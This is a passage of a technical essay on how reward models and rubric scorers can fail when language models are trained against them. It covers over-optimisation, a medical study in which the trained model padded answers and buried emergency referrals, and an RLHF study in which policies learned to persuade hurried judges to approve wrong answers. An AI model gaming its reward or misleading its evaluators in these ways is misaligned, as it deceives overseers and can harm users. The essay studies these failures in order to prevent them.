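Wen and colleagues also worked out what to expect in the simplest case, where the scorer's output is the true reward plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. Part of any rise in the score is then real and the rest is luck, because selecting high scores also selects answers with favourable noise. They solved the relationship numerically, but it has a simple form:

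real share of the gain = sin²(π × (accuracy − 0.5))

| Pairwise accuracy | Real share of the gain in score |
|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 35% |
| 80% | 65% |
| 90% | 90% |

A developer needs to know more than a scorer's accuracy to judge how far to trust its rising score. In the experiments, some scorers fell well off the curve. With one reward model as the truth, the true reward hardly dropped however hard the team optimised for the imitations. With another as the truth, the true reward eventually declined for nearly all the imitations, including some about as accurate as those in the first case. So the errors must have contained more than independent noise, even though random label flips had produced them.

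The choice of test pairs made some difference. Accuracy predicted PPO results best on pairs of very good and middling answers, and best-of-n results best on pairs of middling and poor ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO pushes the policy further than best-of-n does, towards answers near the top of the range. Testing on the policy's own answers instead of the original mixture raised the correlation with PPO results from 0.61 to 0.65, a difference within the margin of error, and lowered the correlation with best-of-n results. Comparing five answers to each prompt instead of two improved prediction slightly. Calibration error was almost useless as a predictor, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.06.

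### Where a higher score stops helping

The evidence is less favourable for reward models that developers might actually use. Malik and colleagues tested whether their benchmark predicted anything useful, first by using 113 reward models for best-of-16 selection on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between benchmark score and results was 0.87. They then used PPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model 17 times, each time with a different reward model. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine benchmarks.

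| Reward models | Score on *RewardBench 2* | Policy's average after PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine decent models from the policy's own family | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three weak models from the same family | 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 | 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0 |
| Two from the same family, trained on different prompts | 67.1 and 65.8 | 57.0 and 58.5 |
| Three built on a different starting model | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

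The benchmark correctly identified the weak models, but scores above about 50 did not predict how good the trained policy would be. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.5, lower than seven of the other eight in its row. The highest-scoring reward model overall improved the policy by 0.4 points, while one that scored 23 points lower improved it by 6.1.

The three reward models in the last row gave the best results of all 17 under best-of-n, so poor scoring of responses doesn't explain that row. They started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which was built separately from the same base model as Tulu. Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply a top reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's family, instead of downloading the finished reward model.

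The plateau has other possible causes. A policy trained on the same kind of preference data without a reward model scored 60.3, so the data or the benchmarks may have limited the scores. The team also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which hides any later decline. And the benchmarks measured skills such as mathematics and instruction following, so the plateau might not appear if experts judged the answers.

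NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* similarly reports that reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench did not always lead to better results on ArenaHard, a test of chat answers. The reward model's size mattered more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, while one trained with a 72-billion-parameter reward model kept its answer lengths much more stable.

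*R-Align* (2026) found that generative reward models' accuracy on three benchmarks had correlations of only 0.37, 0.38 and 0.22 with the quality of the policies they trained. A stricter score, which also requires sound reasoning, had a correlation of 0.95 on one of the benchmarks. But the models' accuracy on that benchmark ranged only from 73% to 76%, so it could hardly have predicted much, even if a 20-point difference would have mattered a great deal. Accuracy is similarly unlikely to help a developer choose among several good reward models.

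### Where accuracy did predict the result

The strongest evidence for accuracy comes from LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, in which people judged the trained policies. Nine reward models each picked preferred answers from the same pool of 128,000, which Llama 3.1 8B had written in response to 8,000 prompts. The team trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's choices and put the copies on a public website, where visitors cast 12,190 votes comparing the copies' answers without knowing which model had written them.

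Accuracy on human preference pairs predicted the votes better than any other single measure of human preference that the team tried. Its correlation with the results reached 0.80 when the team gave more weight to the categories of prompt on which each reward model did worst. LMArena suggests that a reward model's worst category matters more than its average because training can exploit a weakness in any category. But 0.80 was the highest correlation from several weightings, and with only nine reward models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.95.

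Some other measures, such as whether a reward model put 20 language models in the same order as people did, had almost no correlation with the votes. One reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the human ranking of models on hard prompts, but picked the preferred answer in only 57% of individual pairs. The policy trained with it ended up slightly below the untrained Llama. Training depends on choices between individual answers, so a reward model that ranks language models well can still produce a poor policy when used for training.

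The training method probably explains part of the contrast with PPO. LMArena used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without scoring new answers. The reward model chose from a fixed pool once, so the policy could not find unusual answers that the reward model overrated. DPO resembles best-of-n in this respect, and accuracy also predicts results fairly well for best-of-n.

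Better labels have also improved policies trained with reinforcement learning. *CleanRM* (2026) compared ordinary reward models with ones that correct for mistakes in their training labels. An 8-billion-parameter policy trained using GRPO and an ordinary reward model scored 0.67 for safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Two existing correction methods raised the score to 0.71 and 0.73, and produced larger gains on another safety test.

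However, labels can affect the policy in ways that the reward model's accuracy doesn't show. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared ten sets of preference pairs that shared the same prompts and differed mainly in how they chose the two answers. They trained a reward model on each set and, separately, a policy with DPO, so the policies never learned from the reward models. One set paired a large model's answer with a tiny model's and labelled the large model's answer as better. It produced the best policy on average and by far the worst reward model. Across all ten sets, the correlation between reward model and policy performance is about −0.1, but without that set it is about 0.75. A developer who used reward model accuracy to decide which expert labels to buy would usually have chosen well here, but would have rejected the set that produced the best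 policy.

In robotics, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained simulated bodies to stand, walk and run using either human or synthetic labels in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They found that the labels did not have to agree strongly for the trained policies to perform similarly. Two judges can disagree about many pairs of clumsy attempts and still both prefer walking to falling down. An essay or a medical answer can go wrong in more ways, so the result may not carry over to text.

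### A perfect ranking with tiny gaps

Accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between scores, but reinforcement learning depends on them. Suppose a policy is equally likely to give any of three answers:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Scorer A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| Scorer B | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |

Scorer A ranks all three pairs correctly. Scorer B gets one wrong, because it puts answer 2 above answer 3.

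As described earlier, a small training step in the plainest form of policy gradient raises the true reward in proportion to the scorer's advantages (scores minus their average) times the true ones. Summed over the three answers, these products are:

Scorer A: (−0.01)(−0.5) + (0)(0) + (0.01)(0.5) = 0.01

Scorer B: (−0.6)(−0.5) + (0.4)(0) + (0.2)(0.5) = 0.40

The first step with scorer B therefore improves the policy 40 times as much as the first step with scorer A. Scorer B wrongly rates answer 2 highest, but it strongly steers the policy away from the worst answer. With more training, scorer A does better because it would eventually lead the policy to answer 3. Scorer B would lead the policy to always give answer 2, for a true reward of 0.5, the same as at the start.

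*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* proves a general version of this. The key quantity is the reward variance, meaning how widely a scorer's scores spread over the answers that the current policy tends to give to a prompt. The time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small training steps. A second theorem, for a simplified policy with a separate adjustable weight for each answer, shows that a perfectly accurate scorer can be arbitrarily slow while one that gets almost every pair wrong is fast. The inaccurate scorer only has to give one good answer a much higher score than everything else. A third shows that the better of two scorers can depend on the policy, because a scorer may separate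 one policy's answers clearly and give another's nearly identical scores. This might be why reward models from a different family did so badly in the PPO runs of Malik and colleagues, but they did not test it.

The same paper trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of six scorers, treating a large reward model's scores as the true reward. Five scorers were ordinary reward models. The sixth ranked every pair correctly, but its scores were compressed into a narrow range, and it improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did. Over the first pass through the data, improvement in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers.

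The negative figure is weaker evidence against accuracy than it looks, because the paper built the sixth scorer to be both accurate and slow. Accuracy on the policy's own answers and reward variance ranked the five ordinary reward models identically, so we can't tell from the experiment which of the two was responsible. Accuracy on other models' answers ranked them in nearly the opposite order. A developer who tested only on a public dataset of such answers would have chosen the model that scored highest there, at 76%, even though it was right on only 59% of pairs from the policy itself and had the smallest reward variance of the five.

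High variance in a reward model's scores isn't enough either. In a second experiment, with public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it raised its own scores the most, but didn't make the policies better because it was too inaccurate. In the first experiment, the average of variance and accuracy predicted the true improvement better than either alone, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six scorers.

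The size of the problem depends on the training algorithm. Multiplying all of a scorer's outputs by ten doesn't change its judgement, so the experiments first put all the scorers on a common overall scale. Standard GRPO also divides the advantages for each prompt by the standard deviation of that prompt's scores. In the three-answer example, this turns scorer A's 0.01 into 1.22 and scorer B's 0.40 into 0.93, making A's first step about a third better than B's. With this rescaling, the first step depends on the per-prompt correlation described earlier, which is 1.0 for scorer A and 0.76 for scorer B. But rescaling also magnifies noise. If scorer A's outputs varied by 0.01 from one run to the next, the algorithm would treat that variation as a real difference in quality.

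Best-of-n avoids the issue because it uses only the ranking. Scorer A always picks the best answer available, however small the gap. This is one reason accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n better than those of reinforcement learning.

### Errors that do little harm

Suppose scorer C gives the three answers 0.1, 0 and 0.8. Like scorer B, it gets one pair out of three wrong, but that pair is the two worse answers. Both score below C's average of 0.3, so training makes both less likely and moves the policy to answer 3. Scorers B and C have the same accuracy, but B eventually leads the policy to a true reward of 0.5 and C leads it to 1.

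*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* turns this into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. It counts a pair as correct if

score of the worse answer < the larger of (score of the better answer, policy's average score on that prompt)

An error therefore counts only when the worse answer scores at least as high as the policy's average, because training tends to encourage such answers. Estimating the average requires sampling some answers from the policy, which takes little compute compared with a training run.

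Some reward model errors help training. If a policy often gives a mediocre answer and rarely gives an excellent one, accurate scores can keep it on the mediocre answer for a very long time. The mediocre answer is better than average and comes up more often, so it gains probability faster. If the reward model wrongly rates the mediocre answer as terrible, the policy moves straight to the excellent one.

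Partial credit on a rubric can cause the same problem. In one experiment, a small policy had to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the answer with a verb. When it could already follow one instruction much more often than the other, giving half a point for each sometimes taught it only the easier one, while rewarding it only when it followed both taught it both. When the two were about equally hard, both schemes usually worked. In some cases, partial credit succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so a developer has to check how often the policy already meets each criterion.

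To test harm-aware accuracy, the paper trained four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models each, again using another reward model as the truth. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the policies' improvement better than ordinary accuracy did, and choosing the reward model that scored highest on it usually lost less of the possible gain. But its correlation with the improvement never reached 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Giving less weight to answers that the policy rarely writes did not consistently help.

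The measure also needs a different baseline from ordinary accuracy. If both answers come from the policy and half of the policy's answers score below its average, a scorer that guesses at random gets 62.5%, because no mistake is possible in the quarter of pairs where both answers score below the average. A scorer that gave every test answer a lower score than the policy's average would get 100%. Developers should therefore report ordinary accuracy alongside this measure.

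*Reward Auditor* (2025) found a closer link by testing reward models on altered inputs. The Spearman correlation between a reward model's measured risk and the performance of the policy trained with it was −0.88, but the study also tested the policies on altered inputs, so the figure may not apply to ordinary use.

Because these predictors are so uneven, a developer choosing among a few good scorers may learn more from a short trial run with each. LMArena collected about 190 votes per pair of models when it compared its nine policies. At that rate, three candidate scorers, which make three pairs, would need about 570 comparisons. That is within the range a careful replacement test requires anyway.

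### What a low error can guarantee

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) ask when a low average error guarantees a good policy. They measure the reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward on the data, relative to that reward's range. The policy's loss is how far it falls short of the best possible policy.

If the data include every possible answer with some probability, a low enough average error provably limits how much a policy can lose by optimising the scorer's output. The rarer the rarest answer, the lower the average error must be. If a prompt has 100 possible answers, all equally common in the data, and the average error is 0.1% of the score range, the error on any single answer is at most 10%. A policy that fully optimises the scorer's output then loses at most 20% of the range, since the scorer could underrate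 the best answer by 10% and overrate another by 10%. Language models can write so many different answers that the required average error would be too small to achieve.

They also prove that, for any fixed error above zero, there are realistic data distributions under which a scorer meets the target and still produces a bad policy. This can happen when some bad behaviour is rare enough in the data. Suppose 1% of the answers in a test set cite invented sources, and a scorer gives those answers the highest possible reward when they deserve the lowest. If it scores everything else correctly, its average error is 1% and it ranks 98% of random pairs correctly. A policy fully optimised for its scores would always invent sources. Adding more data of the same kind doesn't help, because answers citing invented sources would still make up 1% of it.

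A penalty for drifting from the starting policy makes such extremes harder to reach, but Fluri and colleagues show that similar failures can still occur. These worst-case results show that a highly accurate scorer can fail badly, but they don't show that it usually will. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, more accurate scorers tended to produce better results. The danger is greatest when a bad answer is rare in the test data but the policy can produce it, because training can make that answer common. The scorer's agreement with experts can then fall far below the level measured in the test.

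## How agreement falls once a model is trained against the scorer

Before a scorer replaces experts, a developer tests it on answers that haven't been optimised to score well. Training against the scorer then lowers its agreement with experts in two ways. Training selects answers that the scorer overrates, even if the policy never writes anything new. It also changes the policy, so the scorer has to score answers unlike those in the test. New expert labels help mainly with the second problem.

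### Selecting answers that the scorer overrates

Take the simple case from the previous section, where the score equals the true value plus independent noise and both follow a normal distribution. Let the true values of a policy's answers to a prompt have a standard deviation of 1. If rho is the correlation between score and true value, the scorer ranks a random pair correctly with probability

pairwise agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(rho)/π

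An agreement of 75% means that rho = 0.71, so the noise varies exactly as much as the true value does. (This assumes that the experts are always right.)

If the policy writes 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a perfect scorer would choose an answer 1.77 standard deviations above average in quality. The actual scorer's choice achieves only 0.71 times that gain, or 1.25 above average, but its score is 2.5 above average, so half of the apparent gain is due to chance.

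Agreement also falls when the scorer compares answers it has already picked out as the best, even though neither the scorer nor the policy that wrote them has changed. If two answers each scored highest in a group of 16, the scorer ranks them correctly only about 66% of the time. Top scores like these lie close together, so noise accounts for more of the difference between them.

When the scorer's noise is normally distributed, optimising harder still raises true value, but by less than the score suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) shows that true value rises by a fixed fraction of any gain in score, equal to true value's share of the score's total variance. Here that share is one half, so each extra point of score brings half a point of true value.

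Heavy-tailed noise, in which huge errors are rare but much more common than a normal distribution allows, breaks this rule. A very high score is then more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a quirk that adds an enormous random bonus to its score, unrelated to its quality. The true value of the chosen answer, in standard deviations above average, would be:

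| Answers to choose from | Perfect judgement | Scorer with normal noise | Same scorer with the rare quirk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.60 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 0.00 |

With 1,000 answers, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the quirk, and that answer gets the highest score. With 10,000, an answer with the quirk nearly always gets the highest score, and the gain disappears. Yet the quirk lowers agreement on random pairs by only about 0.05 percentage points, which no realistic test could detect.

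Even heavy-tailed noise can't make the policy worse than it was at the start if the noise is independent of quality, because better answers are still at least as likely to score high as worse ones. The policy can get worse only if the answers the scorer overrates are worse than average. The scorer that rewarded invented sources, described in the previous section, made this kind of error.

### Moving away from the answers that experts judged

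The other cause is distribution shift, in which the policy moves to answers that differ from those the experts labelled. Gao and colleagues use length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers past the point where extra length helps.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that more labels of the same kind won't prevent this loss of agreement. A reward model can't match human preferences on every possible answer, so fitting it produces the best overall match on the answers in its training data, which usually come from the policy before reinforcement learning. A different fit would match human preferences better on the later policy's answers, but even unlimited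 labels on the old answers wouldn't produce it.

Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which trained agents to play video games and move simulated robots. When they collected labels only at the start of training, the agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The labels in this comparison came from the game's real score, so human error can't explain the result.

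Two years later, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) found that whether it mattered to keep collecting labels during training depended on the task. GPT-2 was trained to continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and to summarise text. For the style tasks, 5,000 labels collected at the start worked as well as 5,000 spread over the run. For summaries, where both policies used 60,000 labels, people preferred the one trained with continuing labels on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for the Reddit posts.) The size of the benefit is uncertain because results varied a lot between training runs. For example, in the same comparisons, a policy trained with 60,000 labels lost to one trained with 30,000 on 60% of the Reddit posts.

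Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks may have been less sensitive because they need so little data. A reward model that recognises cheerful sentences probably still works when the policy writes more of them, but a trained policy's summaries can go wrong in ways that the original policy's never did.

### The rise and fall of quality

To measure over-optimisation, Gao and colleagues also used a reward model in place of people. This 6-billion-parameter model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised against each smaller model and tracked the large model's score as the true reward.

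The true reward rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. The curves depend on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from where they started. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true reward is

best-of-n selection: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how fast the scorer's errors cancel the gain. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at a distance of α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using selections from up to 1,000 answers, and it still held with up to 60,000.

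Larger reward models had a smaller β. More labels also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Quality peaked at almost the same distance for a 6-billion-parameter policy as for a 1.2-billion-parameter one. This seems to conflict with NVIDIA's later report that more capable policies exploited their reward models more, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that their curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate the scorer.

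Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to distribution shift, since normally distributed noise can't cause it. Their experiments don't rule out heavy-tailed errors on familiar answers, which would have the same effect.

The same over-optimisation occurs without a separate reward model, so a developer can't avoid it simply by skipping one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and similar methods. With GPT-4 as the judge, the reinforcement learning formula fitted the policies' win rates well. Correcting for answer length did not fix the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

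How far a given number of labels allows a developer to go is the subject of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They treat the problem as choosing among normally distributed answers using M comparisons, with a limit of K on the KL divergence. The best achievable gain then grows roughly as

√(the smaller of K and log M)

If the number of labels is what limits the gain, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. Aouad and colleagues checked how the gain depends on labels using 600 to 300,000 comparisons, which a 70-billion-parameter reward model labeled in place of people. The formula fitted the peak gains closely, although a plain logarithm fitted about as well for the smallest reward model.

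The KL divergence K should therefore grow with log M, where M is the number of labels. In best-of-n selection, K is about log n − 1, so the number of answers to choose from, n, can grow roughly in proportion to M. Aouad and colleagues selected among or reweighted existing answers instead of training a policy. Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence for the same gain, so their exact limit on K doesn't transfer to it, but the steeply diminishing returns from adding labels are still a reason to collect later labels on the new policy's answers.

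### New labels, or old labels with new weights

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta trained five successive versions of its chat models with reinforcement learning and related methods. Before each round, Meta gathered new preference data on the latest models' answers to keep the reward model accurate on them. It collected about 1.4 million comparisons in total.

Gao and colleagues estimated what such rounds could achieve. If a developer trains a new reward model after each of k equal steps, and α and β stay the same throughout, the true reward at distance d rises by

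β × d × log k

The extra gain comes entirely from reducing the β term. The α term, which includes the loss from ordinary noise, does not change. The formula must stop holding after some number of rounds, since it would otherwise imply unlimited improvement.

Fresh labels won't necessarily keep agreement at its original level, because training can make a policy's answers more alike and so harder to rank. Meta's reward model for helpfulness picked the answer people preferred in 81% of pairs where they found it significantly better, but in only 55% where they found the difference negligible.

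Labelling continuously is hard to organise. Ziegler and colleagues often noticed a drop in label quality only after the reward model had learned from the bad labels, and a bug in any part of the system stopped the whole run. They recommended working in batches: train the policy against a frozen reward model, label a batch of its new answers, then update the reward model. (A later section covers Ye and Benton's protocol for relabelling during training.)

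Ackermann and colleagues tried to correct for the shift without any new labels. Their method gives more weight to old pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

weight of a pair = product, over its two answers, of (probability under the current policy / probability under the original policy)

A pair counts four times as much if both answers are now twice as likely as before, and a quarter as much if both are half as likely. After every 100,000 training samples, the team recalculated these weights, refitted the reward model, and continued training. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, since the refitted reward model should be most accurate near the latest policy.

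On a summarisation task judged by another reward model, a 1-billion-parameter policy beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time after ordinary PPO and 73.6% after three stages of the new method. When GPT-4.1 nano provided both the labels and the final judgements, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

Much of this improvement may come from the new KL penalty. In a separate set of single runs, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, and changing only the penalty raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two stages and 71.7% with three. The team also had to flatten the weights to stop a few enormous ones from dominating. They raised each weight to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into about 1.01. Reweighting also can't supply information that the old labels lack. For example, if no expert judged an answer with an invented source, the reward model won't learn to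 penalise one, however the labels are weighted.

### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how training against a rubric can go wrong, even though rubrics are supposed to be harder to exploit because each criterion is explicit. In the study, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, was trained on medical questions with GRPO. A judge checked each answer against the criteria for that question, typically 20 to 30, and the reward was the usual weighted sum of the judge's verdicts.

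The study then scored the policy on two sets of *HealthBench* criteria. Coverage is the score on criteria specific to each question, similar to those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that training never used, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear. Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

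The trained policy wrote about four times as much as the untrained one. When prompted with "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in verbose text. Another answer did not advise calling an ambulance until more than 2,000 characters in.

A weighted sum gives a fixed number of points for each criterion, however hard or important it is. Deciding whether a baby needs emergency care takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, but a reminder to drink fluids is easy to add and may be worth just as many points. A policy can therefore get the critical decision wrong and make up the points by meeting easier criteria.

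Before training the model, the study confirmed this incentive by editing 300 of its answers. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, and recommending an unnecessary high-risk test changed it by 0.3. Paraphrasing an answer changed the reward by about one point, so the effects of the deletion and the test recommendation were no bigger than noise.

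To find out what caused the fall in appropriateness, the study changed one part of the training at a time:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 |
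| Same criteria in groups, all of which must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Length alone did not cause the drop in appropriateness, since answers 42% shorter were hardly more appropriate. The choice of evaluating judge did not cause it either, because a judge from another company ranked the models in nearly the same order. The training data could not be the only cause, since fine-tuning the model to imitate ready-made answers from the same data collection, each the best of six by rubric score, raised appropriateness to 66.3. The strong KL penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness, but mainly by preventing the policy from learning.

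Grouping the criteria helped more. A group covering the emergency decision, for example, earns credit only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Suppose a group has four equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets each of the first three half the time, independently. Improving on the fourth then raises the average reward half as much as it would under a weighted sum. If the policy meets each of the first three 95% of the time, the same improvement raises the average reward 3.4 times as much as it would under a weighted sum. Grouping therefore favours completing an important part of the answer over meeting scattered criteria.

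Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Rewriting each group as a short description with a condition for failure, such as delaying urgent care, recovered nearly 40%, as did asking the judge for one overall score on the original list. The rest of the loss remained. Points from different groups still add up, so the policy could still raise its score by adding material.

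Adding one missing criterion to the ordinary weighted sum also raised appropriateness, to 34.2, almost as much as grouping did. The criterion required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. The study doesn't count this addition as part of its method, because the criterion resembles what the physicians' criteria test. Developers can still add it easily, and combining it with the rewritten groups brought appropriateness to 43.1.

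Language models rather than clinicians judged all these answers. In an earlier check, the main evaluator, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, had agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, with a balanced F1 of 0.62 against 0.65. It did worst on criteria about complex responses, at 0.45 against 0.57. The size of the loss depended on the judge, from 28 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 19 with GPT-5.6-luna and 8 with Doubao-lite, which comes from the same model family as the training judge. The direction of the change is well supported, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna both preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the weighted sum when they compared pairs of answers without a rubric. They disagreed about whether the version with rewritten groups was better than the untrained model.

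The verdicts also show that agreement fell during training, at least between judges. The share of the physicians' criteria on which Doubao-lite passed answers that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed rose from 28% before training to about 45% after. A developer who checked the policy only with a model related to the training judge would have missed most of the damage.

The result varies by subject. With the same criteria for every subject, training with a weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in dialogue, but raised it by 16 in creative and practical writing. The study doesn't establish why it rose in writing.

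### KL penalties

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, worked like stopping training early. The policy drifted less, but at any given distance from the start, its true reward was the same with or without the penalty. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

In the medical study, weak penalties with the weighted sum reduced coverage and barely changed appropriateness. With the rewritten groups, a moderate penalty raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 48.0 and still left coverage at 30.5, about four points above the untrained model. A penalty may therefore work better when the scorer has fewer errors for the model to exploit.

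A limit on KL divergence is also a crude safeguard, because KL divergence doesn't measure harm. Gao and colleagues point out that a small but well-aimed change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour. Moving a warning from the first line of a medical answer to the last might be such a change.

### Ensembles

With an ensemble, several reward models score each answer, and the developer distrusts high scores on which they disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random starting points, and compared three ways of combining their scores. For example:

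| | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 6.0 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Answer B | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

One model probably overrates answer A. The mean still favours A, while the two cautious rules favour B.

In the experiments, a larger reward model again stood in for people, and in some runs the team flipped 25% of the training labels. Under best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious rules prevented over-optimisation, but the mean did not when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model with noisy labels needed a penalty 20 times as large, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse.

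Ensembles protect well against random errors, because five models are unlikely to all overrate the same answer by chance, but much less well against errors that all the members learned from the same data. If every member prefers longer answers, even the lowest of the five scores will favour length. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* cites later work in which ensembles reduced this kind of exploitation without eliminating it. The members of Coste and colleagues' ensembles also shared a base model, so members with different data and base models might do better.

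### Early stopping

Early stopping needs a measure of quality that is independent of the training reward, because the reward usually keeps rising after quality has peaked. Meta trained with PPO for 200 to 400 steps and used results on held-out prompts to decide when to stop. Held-out prompts can show whether the policy has merely memorised its training prompts, but they can't expose over-optimisation if the same scorer grades the answers, because it will overrate the same kinds of answer. In the medical study, coverage improved even on questions not in the training data.

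The checks must also start early. In the medical study's repeat training runs, which saved the policy every 50 steps, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 by the first checkpoint and to 23.8 by step 300. More than 60% of the drop came in the first sixth of the run. A developer who waited until step 50 to send answers to experts would have had no good trained checkpoint to go back to.

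## When matching the experts is not matching what people value

A reward model can match its experts closely and still train a bad policy if the experts' judgments are a poor guide to what people value. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't help, because the reward model then matches the same judgments more closely.

A reward model can match the experts and still miss what people value in four ways. Hurried experts may approve answers they would reject after a careful check. Careful experts may want something different from the people who will use the answers. A majority label leaves out everyone who disagreed with it. And a small but consistent preference may not show up in an average over thousands of pairs but still shape the policy. The reward model can pass an agreement test in all four cases, because the test only compares it with the experts' verdicts.

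### Judges with three minutes

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, paid people to judge a policy's answers before and after reinforcement learning. (A different Wen led the study of ten reward models described earlier.)

In the reading task, the policy chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for it. The judges were 35 freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. The team determined the right answers to the reading questions from the verdicts of three to five people who had no time limit, and checked the programs with an average of 34 tests per problem.

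The team trained the reading policy with two reward models. One imitated people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other imitated general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers.

| | Reading, specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in human approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
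| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, but a developer who relied on these judges would have concluded that training had worked. The last row covers only questions the policy got wrong both before and after training.

The programming reward also shows that an agreement test can mislead. In a pilot, the students had tested each program with an average of 2.4 simple cases, so the team rewarded the policy whenever its program passed the two easiest official tests. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between students. True correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with the students' verdicts. Under the parity rule, the crude reward was nearly good enough to replace the students and would have scored higher than a perfect measure of correctness.

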